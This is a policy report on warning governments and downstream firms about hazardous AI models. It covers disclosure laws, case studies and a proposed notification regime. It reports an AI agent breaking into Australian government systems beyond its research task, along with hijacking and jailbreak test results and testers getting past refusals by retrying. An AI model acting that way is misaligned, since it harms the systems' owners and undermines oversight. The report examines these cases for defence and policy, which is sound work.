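| Law | Who hears about the discovery | Deadline | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53, with the Code of Practice | Downstream providers that ask | 14 days after the request | Updated documentation, which may or may not describe the danger |
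| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | AI Office | Five business days after the developer completes its revised report | New assessment of the risk and safeguards |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 (from December 2027) | Distributors, deployers and importers, if a high-risk system built on the model breaks the rules | No fixed number of days | Notice of the breach and of the correction, withdrawal or recall |
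| California's SB 53 | Nobody | None until an incident occurs, then 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | After an incident, the state gets a short description |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody | None until an incident occurs, then 72 hours | After an incident, the state gets a report |
| China's generative AI measures | Authorities, if the service has produced illegal content | Promptly | Report on the content |
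| China's rules on software flaws | The ministry, and users who need an update, if the danger counts as a vulnerability | Two days for the ministry, promptly for users | The risk and the remedy |

None of these laws guarantees the software firm an unprompted warning. It would get one only if its product were a high-risk system that broke the rules and that it had bought from someone else, or if Chinese regulators treated the weak refusals as a software flaw. After an attack, Californian and New York law would require the developer to inform the state, but the software firm would still have no right to be told.

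If a European developer supplies an AI model to hospitals in Kenya, the AI Act does not require anyone to notify the Kenyan government. The EU must notify the importing country when a pesticide it has banned is exported, but it has no equivalent rule for AI.

The EU has stopped relying on documentation for one kind of dangerous capability. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans systems designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that can foreseeably be made to produce such material without significant technical changes, unless they have reasonable and adequate safeguards. Providers must correct misuse that they observe or that others report. A warning to a deployer who wanted to make such images would not have protected the people in them.

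### System cards and usage policies

Developers also publish information that no law requires. A system card is a report, usually released with a new model, on how the developers tested the model, what dangers they found and what safeguards they added. The best ones are well over a hundred pages long and describe dangerous capabilities in far more detail than the EU's Annex XII requires. A hospital's technical staff could use one to learn how often the model invents facts or follows malicious instructions hidden in a document.

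How much AI companies disclose about their models varies widely. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two scores are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed some questions and added companies. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about training data and how people used their models after release. The index covers many subjects besides safety, so a low score doesn't prove that a company hid a danger.

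Safety information is scarcer for finished products. The *2025 AI Agent Index* examined 30 widely used AI agents and found that the developers of 25 had published no results from internal safety tests. Some developers had published tests of the underlying model, but those may not show what happens once the agent can send emails or make purchases.

The problem is worse among the many small developers who share open models. A 2024 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards, the short descriptions that accompany models on the hosting platform Hugging Face. Developers usually filled in the section on training but often left out those on limitations and evaluation. A downstream firm would need these sections most, but the EU's AI Act exempts developers of smaller open models from having to supply the missing documentation.

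Usage policies reach more customers, because a firm normally has to accept one before it gets an account. They forbid uses such as weapons development and fraud, and often require extra checks when the model gives medical or legal advice. But the software firm cannot learn from a rule against making weapons that the model can help make them, or that the firm's own copy will help after a few hours of training.

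## What happened when governments and firms were warned about particular AI models?

Recipients acted fastest when a warning named a specific fault in something they controlled. General warnings about a model's dangers are much harder to connect to anything recipients did. The cases below come from 2025 and 2026, and none has a control group like those in the computer security trials. They can show who received a warning, how long each step took and where it was held up, but usually not whether the recipient would have acted without it.

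### The American assessment of DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight language model. On 30 September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models, published an assessment of R1 and two later DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warned that the models' weaknesses could put application developers, consumers and US national security at risk.

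One weakness was hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

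A firm that uses DeepSeek to answer customers' emails can respond to the first finding by limiting what the agent may open or send, and it has good reason to, because its own passwords are at risk. It has less reason to respond to the second, since the victims of a jailbroken model will mostly be other people.

The assessment was a public notice. NIST also sent it to subscribers of its email bulletin, but CAISI had no list of the firms that had downloaded the models. The announcement described the dangers but did not suggest precautions, which an export notification under the Rotterdam Convention has to include.

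NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek also mixed safety findings with commercial ones. It reported that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, and quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) repeated the official description of Chinese models as "adversary AI". A buyer in Brazil or Indonesia could reasonably wonder whether this was a safety warning or a sales pitch. A hazard notice is less persuasive when the sender wants to sell a rival product, though the tests may be sound and a sceptical firm could repeat some of them on its own copy of the model.

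Downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025 before CAISI published its warning on 30 September, so that growth can't show whether the warning worked. To measure its effect, researchers would need monthly figures from before and after that date, for DeepSeek and for similar models that CAISI had not assessed. Even a fall in downloads would be hard to interpret, because DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, the day before the warning, and some users would have switched to it anyway.

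CAISI later assessed other Chinese models. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated that American developers tend to lead Chinese ones by roughly eight months. Such comparisons help governments follow the competition, but they don't include advice on safer use for firms that already run the models.

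### How countries decided on DeepSeek

Several governments took different actions on DeepSeek months before CAISI published anything. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January 2025, ten days after R1's release. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices on 4 February but did not restrict public use. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in mid-February on the privacy regulator's advice, and resumed them in late April after changing its privacy policy. Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google in June to remove the app from their German stores.

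India's technology minister, by contrast, said in January that the country would host DeepSeek's model on its own servers. Similarly, Microsoft offered R1 to customers through its cloud service, but its president, Brad Smith, told US senators in May that the company did not let employees use DeepSeek's app.

These decisions were a little like import responses, since each authority assessed the same product and made its own decision, but they mainly concerned the hosted app, which sends users' data to China. Running a copy on a local server solves that problem but doesn't remove the weaknesses CAISI later found, because a model's susceptibility to hijacking comes with its weights. An authority that approved local copies early in 2025 would therefore have had good reason to review its approval in September.

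The speed of the first decisions also suggests that well-staffed regulators can act on news reports and their own enquiries. Italy did not need another government to notify it. A formal notice would be more useful in countries where nobody is assigned to follow news about AI models.

### Four days' notice of Kimi K3

A warning about Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, came before people could download it. Moonshot opened hosted access on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released the results of their joint tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

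The testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. A separate test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

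The assessment could reassure a large bank with a security team, because it showed that Kimi K3 was well behind models the bank already had to worry about. But it could alarm a small firm with old servers, which learned that a model capable of attacking networks like its own would soon be free to download and that it had four days to prepare. In that time a technician can install overdue updates but can't replace an old system.

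Moonshot published the weights, and by September Kimi K3 was among the highest-scoring open-weight models on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The two institutes had not asked Moonshot to wait, so the release doesn't show that Moonshot ignored them.

### Warning defenders about the next models

UK AISI also tried to give defenders more warning by estimating when dangerous abilities would reach open models. In June 2026, Andrew Strait, a senior official there, said open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

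UK AISI published its test results the following month in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. UK AISI describes the gap as preparation time, during which defenders who can use the best closed models can fix their systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

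Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. The warning implied that open models would match them between roughly August and November 2026 if they stayed four to seven months behind. That range is a planning estimate, because UK AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

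Public warnings of this kind also reach attackers. The report named GLM-5.2 as the most cyber-capable open model at the time of testing. It estimated that one long attack run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by trying again. A competent criminal could have discovered all this in an afternoon, so publication probably helped defenders more than attackers. That would change if a notice explained how to do something attackers couldn't already do.

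### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public and offered access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted them to use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. The same month, the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of large banks to a meeting about the model's risks.

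Repairs followed, but unevenly. In a single release of its Firefox browser that April, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. But at the time of the announcement, Anthropic said that maintainers had patched fewer than 1 per cent of the vulnerabilities the model had found. Mozilla employs engineers who can check and repair hundreds of flaws, but volunteers maintain much other software in their spare time, and an AI model can generate reports faster than they can read them.

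A control group matters less here than in most of the other cases. One of the flaws had gone unnoticed in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, so its maintainers would very probably not have found it that month without help. However, Project Glasswing didn't only give notice; it also temporarily restricted everyone else's access to the model. If Anthropic had warned the same 50 organisations and released the model to the public on the same day, those organisations would have had to fix flaws before attackers using the same model could exploit them.

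Organisations outside the programme mostly received general advice. In May, Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government agencies that they did "not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected and should fix long-neglected security basics instead, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning. They advised organisations to install updates faster and to deal with old, unsupported systems before attackers found them, according to Cyber Daily.

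The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advised boards to accept that websites would sometimes go down briefly while staff installed urgent updates. Fear of being blamed for an outage is one reason technicians put off fixing known flaws, and this advice gives them some protection. Each organisation still has to work out which of its own systems are at risk.

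### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

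The portal was the kind of system the general warnings had described. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* calls it a dated legacy system, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later called the break-in "not super-sophisticated". The agency had not repaired or replaced the portal in the few weeks since the warnings, though that is a short time for a large agency, and nobody had told its staff that this particular portal had a vulnerability.

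OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, just under 83 days after the break-in. Counting from the American date of the break-in, 18 June, gives 84 days. OpenAI explained that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The model had read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that it saw patient records.

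The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, about 88 days after the break-in. The tabled documents show where the time went.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet recorded the break-in | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI knew but had not told the agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The email waited for someone to read it | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
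| The agency confirmed the flaw and closed the portal | 11 to 15 September | About 4 days |

OpenAI's delay after the discovery drew most of the criticism but accounts for about a third of the total. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, the flaw would already have been open for almost eight weeks. A deadline for reporting incidents starts only when someone notices the incident, so a developer that doesn't monitor its agents can meet a strict deadline and still warn people far too late.

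The 36 hours the email sat unread could also matter. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is right, an attacker could have used the flaw before anyone read the email.

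### The right inbox

OpenAI emailed its warning to an address the public uses to report security flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. His deputy, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

Kwon apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI's staff had seen the matter as a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Their choice was partly right, because the inbox belonged to the team that could repair the portal, and that team closed the portal four days before the prime minister's office heard about the matter. A minister's office would have had to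 pass a letter on to the same technicians.

However, the technicians rated the incident as low impact and were slow to report it upwards. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not find out for nine days. By then OpenAI had disclosed six incidents in other countries, and government staff worried that it might announce this one too. The agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. Albanese told the public on 24 September.

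The warning reached both technicians and ministers, who needed different information, so one email to one address was unlikely to serve both. The technicians needed to know how the agent got in. Ministers needed to know that a company's AI had entered a government system without permission, because they might want to change the law or ask which other agencies were affected.

The case gives unusually good evidence that a notice changed what its recipient did. The agency had not noticed the break-in for almost 83 days, then closed the portal within six days of the email. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The agency could also solve the problem itself, with little disruption, by switching off a website that mostly served researchers.

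Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer and had not chosen to use the model, so a warning sent only to downstream parties would not have reached it. OpenAI could identify the agency because OpenAI's logs recorded which website the agent had entered. If someone else had been running a downloaded model, those logs would not have recorded this.

### Earlier warnings with less information

OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. Kwon told the hearing that the company now thinks it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The company also began to monitor models in real time during training tests. When an agent hacked a New South Wales government system around the end of September, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours. This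 is only one case, and it happened under national scrutiny, but it suggests that better monitoring can remove most of the delay.

Early notices will contain more mistakes than later ones. On the day of the announcement, Marles said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared entirely normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public. Recipients of early warnings therefore also need updates, and some will spend time on false alarms.

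The Medicare email was one of many such notices. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports how many organisations OpenAI had told about unauthorised activity by its agents, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) explains that the total covers notices sent by 26 September. OpenAI started reviewing its records after its agents broke into the hosting platform Hugging Face in July. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Few developers could afford that, so a duty to search old records thoroughly would be much harder for a small company to meet. Anthropic similarly searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the hearing it had found no such breaches of Australian government sites.

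These notices could provide better evidence than any single case. OpenAI is sending them over several months as it works through its records, so researchers could check whether organisations notified early repaired their systems sooner than those still waiting, much as the Heartbleed experiment did. The comparison would be weaker than a randomised trial because OpenAI may deal with the most serious cases first.

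### Files marked as unsafe

Hugging Face also issues its own warnings by scanning uploaded files and marking suspicious ones as unsafe, but it usually leaves them available to download. Many of these warnings concern pickle files, an older format that can run hidden code on a user's computer as soon as a program opens the file, regardless of what the model inside can do.

By April 2025 Protect AI, a security company that scans models for the platform, had checked about 1.4 million repositories and found unsafe or suspicious material in 51,700 models. That is under 4 per cent, which is too few for users to start ignoring the warnings out of habit. The bigger problem is that many users never see them, because the warnings appear on a web page and programmers often have their software download the files directly.

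Download counts for files marked with a warning would be poor evidence that people ignore warnings, because they include downloads by people who never saw the mark, security researchers who wanted a malicious file to study, and automated systems that download the same file repeatedly. Hugging Face could test the warning's effect by requiring a random half of users to confirm that they had read it before the download began.

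Hugging Face responds quickly when someone reports a particular file. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that the platform's scanner had failed to flag. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours, but this did not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

### What Australia did next

In response to the Medicare breach, the Australian minister responsible for Services Australia asked the agency to move the portal's data to a newer, better-protected government site. In October the government also took other websites offline and patched them after researchers used AI to find flaws in them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

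On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. One, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The review creates no duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that Albanese plans to include mandatory reporting and a new regulator in a 2027 bill. Until then, developers decide for themselves whether to tell anyone, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament.

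The government also expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. Without it, a developer that discovers an old break-in from its records has a reason to keep quiet, especially if the victim would probably never notice. Too much protection would let a company escape the consequences of careless testing by reporting the break-in afterwards.

The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, so agencies and companies that run similar portals have to learn what they can from OpenAI's email and the messages tabled in parliament.

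## How would a notification regime for hazardous AI models work?

A notification regime would settle in advance who must warn whom about a dangerous AI model, how quickly, and how the recipient can respond. At present developers and governments mostly decide this case by case, as OpenAI did when it chose an inbox for its warning about the Medicare portal. Nobody appears to have published a plan for applying the Rotterdam Convention's procedure to AI models. The design below adapts that procedure. No government has tried it, although parts of it come from several published proposals.

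### The nearest proposals

The closest proposal comes from *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024), which drew on interviews with 66 experts. Developers, outside testers and independent researchers would report the dangerous capabilities they find to a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to defenders, meaning the agencies and companies able to reduce the danger, before the public hears about the capabilities.

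In one hypothetical scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the US cyber agency, which confirms the result. The developer tightens its security and works with federal agencies, using the model to find and repair weak systems. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

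O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinating office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That cost is nearly twice the annual budget of the Rotterdam Convention. Their plan covers only the United States and keeps the reports private, so a firm that builds on a reported model would have no right to be told about the danger.

In software security, researchers who find a flaw routinely tell the program's maker privately and allow time for a repair before they tell the public. A shared catalogue gives each known flaw a number. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a similar process and catalogue for AI models, which would cover any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended scope.

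The same flaw often affects models from several companies, and the person who finds it has to work out whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems let the reporter stay anonymous. They built a single form, with six required answers, that a reporter can send to several developers, security bodies and incident registries at once. A reporter could use it to notify two developers of a flaw their models share, but it isn't designed for notifying a hospital that uses one of those models.

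Williams and colleagues expect governments will have to make original developers reduce the risks of modification, for instance by limiting the changes customers can make to a model. They also want governments to be ready to impose duties on some of the firms that modify models. These could include testing a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting any risks, which would let warnings travel back up the supply chain.

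Most proposals for AI treaties aim to control models rather than to notify others about them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and recommends a treaty under which AI safety institutes would audit the largest models and could pause their development. *Beyond a piecemeal approach* (Villalobos and Maas) favours a framework convention, which starts with broad duties and adds detail later through protocols. The convention would include specific duties from the start only where states already agree. A duty to notify might qualify because it is less demanding for governments than a pause, though the blocked listings under the Rotterdam Convention are a reason for caution.

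### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have started to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which they announced in September 2026 after a summit in Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which promise "a bilateral communication channel". The American statement uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one uses "AI".

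The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the US and China should each be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving their models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. It was also unclear what counted as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the word covered a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash.

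The same article gives a good reason to have a channel anyway. If AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, as OpenAI's did in Australia, neither government has a clear way to assure the other that this isn't an attack. A message within hours might prevent retaliation, even if the recipient could do nothing about the model. A hazard notice offers a separate benefit, which is time to take precautions.

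The officials at each end of a hotline also need information to send. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September sets no reporting deadlines either. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides AI oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no central body for AI safety. On this account, both governments need to fix their domestic reporting before a hotline can carry much information.

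The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. A duty to warn would need to be in writing, because the officials on duty have to know which events to report and whom to call. Even a well-designed channel would leave out every other country, including those whose firms use American and Chinese models.

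### What to put on the list

A regime could list hazardous models by name, or it could cover every model that reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Names are easier to check, but a list of names would soon miss renamed and altered copies of an open-weight model.

A capability level, such as the ability to break into a small company's network without human help, would also cover models that don't exist yet. But somebody has to test each model against it, and the tests are crude. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test can greatly change a model's score. They also cite a researcher named Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer questions about biology and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon.

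A workable list would combine the two approaches. Governments would agree on the capability levels, and an expert body would name the models that reach them. Any model derived from a listed one would also be listed until a test showed that it no longer posed the hazard.

The amount of computing used in training could determine which developers have to run the tests. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their main thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold range. This measure works as a first filter, but a downstream firm can't learn from it what could go wrong with a model.

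### Who can start a notice

The developer will often be the first to know about a danger but has reasons to keep quiet. O'Brien and colleagues mention the fear of leaking trade secrets and of damaging the company's reputation. Some tests also carry legal risks, since a researcher who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets might break the law by receiving them.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of relying on self-reporting. It has no formal inspections and depends on what its members choose to share. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. An AI regime should therefore require developers to report dangers, but also let recognised testing institutes issue provisional notices on their own, including on evidence from independent researchers.

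A provisional notice would lapse after 30 days unless an institute in another region reproduced the result. This copies the Rotterdam rule that two regions must have acted, but replaces national bans, which take years, with a test that takes weeks. Confirmation from a second region would also make the notice more credible. A buyer in Brazil who distrusted an American warning about a Chinese model might accept one that testers in Singapore had confirmed. The second institute would need access to the model, which is easy if the weights are open. If the model is hosted, the law may have to require the developer to provide access.

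Each notice should also have an urgency rating. O'Brien and colleagues suggest borrowing from the scheme the US cyber agency uses for software flaws, which has levels such as "track", "attend" and "act". If only a few notices a year reached the "act" level, a small ministry could ignore most of the others without missing the most serious ones.

### Who receives it, and by when

The coordinator could send information in stages, beginning with the people who can fix something. The periods below are starting points for discussion and run from the day of the finding.

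| Deadline | Recipients | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | The developer and the coordinator | All the evidence, including how testers got round the safeguards |
| 7 days | A small group of defenders, such as makers of the software at risk, large hosting platforms and regional cyber response teams | What the model can attack and how to protect it |
| 14 days | Government contact points and registered downstream firms | The hazard, the precautions and a reply form |
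| 30 days | The public | The confirmed notice, without attack methods |

If attackers are already using the capability, the coordinator should skip the stages and warn everyone at once.

The developer of a hosted model can supply a list of its business customers, who would each have to pass the notice on to the deployers they serve. For an open-weight model, the coordinator would need a public register where firms can record which model they use and a contact address. Registration would be voluntary for most firms, so the register would be incomplete, but governments could require hospitals, banks and their own agencies to register.

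If the deadline for notification starts when a developer finds a problem, developers also need a duty to look for problems, as the delay over the Medicare break-in showed. Developers of the largest models would have to retest them after release and monitor their own agents.

### What a recipient can reply

For a hosted model, a government could give any of the replies the Rotterdam Convention allows. If it refused the model, the developer would stop serving accounts in that country. Some users would disguise their location, but most hospitals and banks would not.

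A refusal is less effective against an open-weight model. The government could forbid its own agencies, domestic hosting companies and regulated businesses to use the model, but it couldn't recall the copies on private computers. The reply form should state this limit so that ministers don't overestimate the protection a refusal gives.

If a government doesn't answer, the regime could apply the precautions in the notice as default conditions. A hosted customer in that country could keep using the model only after confirming that it had taken those precautions. This avoids both cutting off a hospital because an official missed a deadline and treating silence as full consent.

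Companies need a different reply form, one that lets them say they don't use the model, have taken the precautions, have stopped using the model or need help. These replies would also show the coordinator how far the warning had spread, which the export notification system cannot do with an acknowledgement alone.

### How a notice ends

A warning that stays in force after the danger has passed wastes people's time and makes them less likely to read the next one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the related problem of how governments should decide when to relax a treaty that limits AI development. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but the danger may outlast it. Governments may not accept the judgement of an expert panel, even though a panel can judge the danger more accurately. Finke recommends that such a treaty have a fixed period followed by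 conditions that a new organisation would set.

A hazard notice could expire after six months unless the expert body reviewed the evidence again and renewed it. The developer or a downstream firm could ask for an earlier review if it had new test results.

If the developer repairs an open-weight model, the repaired version should not carry the notice, but the notice on the old version should stay because people still have copies. A notice can become misleading when many other models acquire the same ability, because users might switch to an unlisted model that is just as dangerous. The expert body should then replace the notice with one that covers all of these models.

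### A sample notice

The model, names, dates and results in the following notice are all invented. The notice uses several headings from the Rotterdam Convention's export notification and from the report form that O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

| Heading | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| Number and urgency | 2027-014, "act" |
| Model | Quillfen-3, open weights, released on 9 February 2027 by Quillfen AI (postal address and security contact) |
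| Copies covered | All copies of the released files under any name, and all models made by modifying them, unless a registered test shows that the hazard has gone |
| Hazard | Once someone gives it initial access, the model can take over a small, poorly defended company network without human help. Further training can remove its refusals, even when the firm doing the training does not intend this. |
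| Evidence | Institutes in two regions tested the model. It completed a simulated attack in 40 of 100 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real attacks would probably succeed less often. |
| Who is at risk | Any organisation with overdue security updates, whether or not it uses Quillfen-3 |
| If you run the model | Run the enclosed refusal test after every modification. Don't give the model passwords or network access that it doesn't need. Keep records of what it does. |
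| If you host the files | Show this notice before every download, including downloads by software. Attach it to modified versions. |
| If you don't use the model | Install overdue updates, starting with systems connected to the internet. Close remote access that nobody uses. |
| Government reply | By 14 May 2027: accept, accept on conditions, refuse or send an interim response, with any request for help |
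| Information withheld | The method of removing refusals and the records of the attacks. National cyber response teams may ask the coordinator for them. |
| Expiry | 30 September 2027, unless renewed |

The notice gives the number of attempts because a percentage alone doesn't show how precise the estimate is. A model that succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts has a true success rate of roughly 30 to 50 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If it had succeeded in 4 of 10, the range would be about 12 to 74 per cent, and a technician would have much less reason to rely on the 40 per cent figure.

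The notice omits the model's architecture, training data and training methods. O'Brien and colleagues would exclude these from reports because competitors could copy them. A hospital doesn't need them to protect itself, but it does need to know the exact version of the model, as do the people who repair it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a model's name isn't enough information, since the same model may reach users in several versions and through many products.

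The refusal test should come as a program that a firm can run without knowing how to design such a test. Otherwise the notice would not meet the condition that recipients be able to act on it. A firm with no technical staff could ask its software supplier to run the test, and the supplier could run it once for all its customers.

### Copies pass no customs post

Customs officers can stop a shipment of pesticide, but they cannot stop someone from downloading a model, and a notice attached to the model's files can get lost as people copy them. If the notice had an 80 per cent chance of staying attached each time someone modified and re-uploaded the model, only about 51 per cent of copies would still carry it after three rounds (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

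Hosting platforms could record which model each upload was derived from and attach that model's hazard notice automatically. The chance of a notice surviving each round of modification might then rise to 98 per cent, in which case about 94 per cent of copies would still carry it after three rounds. People who wanted to hide a model's origin could still lie about it, but most firms that modify a model for ordinary business have no reason to.

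Companies that rent out computing power are another checkpoint, because many firms can't run a large model on their own machines. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could refuse to run a dangerous model or shut down a system that misbehaves. A milder rule would require them to show the notice to customers who load a listed model, though they would need a way to recognise the model without reading customers' private data. Neither approach would reach someone who runs a small model at home.

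The release date is the best substitute for a border. A developer could offer hosted access first, let institutes test the model, and send out any notice 30 days before publishing the weights. Moonshot planned an 11-day gap between opening access to Kimi K3 and releasing its weights, so there is some precedent. A compulsory wait is a temporary restriction, which goes somewhat beyond notice, but without it defenders would be warned only after attackers had copies of the weights.

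### Fine-tuning changes the product

A notice about an AI model may be wrong after a firm fine-tunes the model or connects it to new tools, whereas a pesticide usually reaches the farm with the same active ingredient it had when it left the factory.

The Rotterdam Convention only partly deals with variants, by allowing particular formulations of a pesticide to be listed and weaker ones left out. Manufacturers sell a limited number of formulations, but anyone with a suitable computer can make a new version of an AI model in an afternoon, so no expert body could assess every version.

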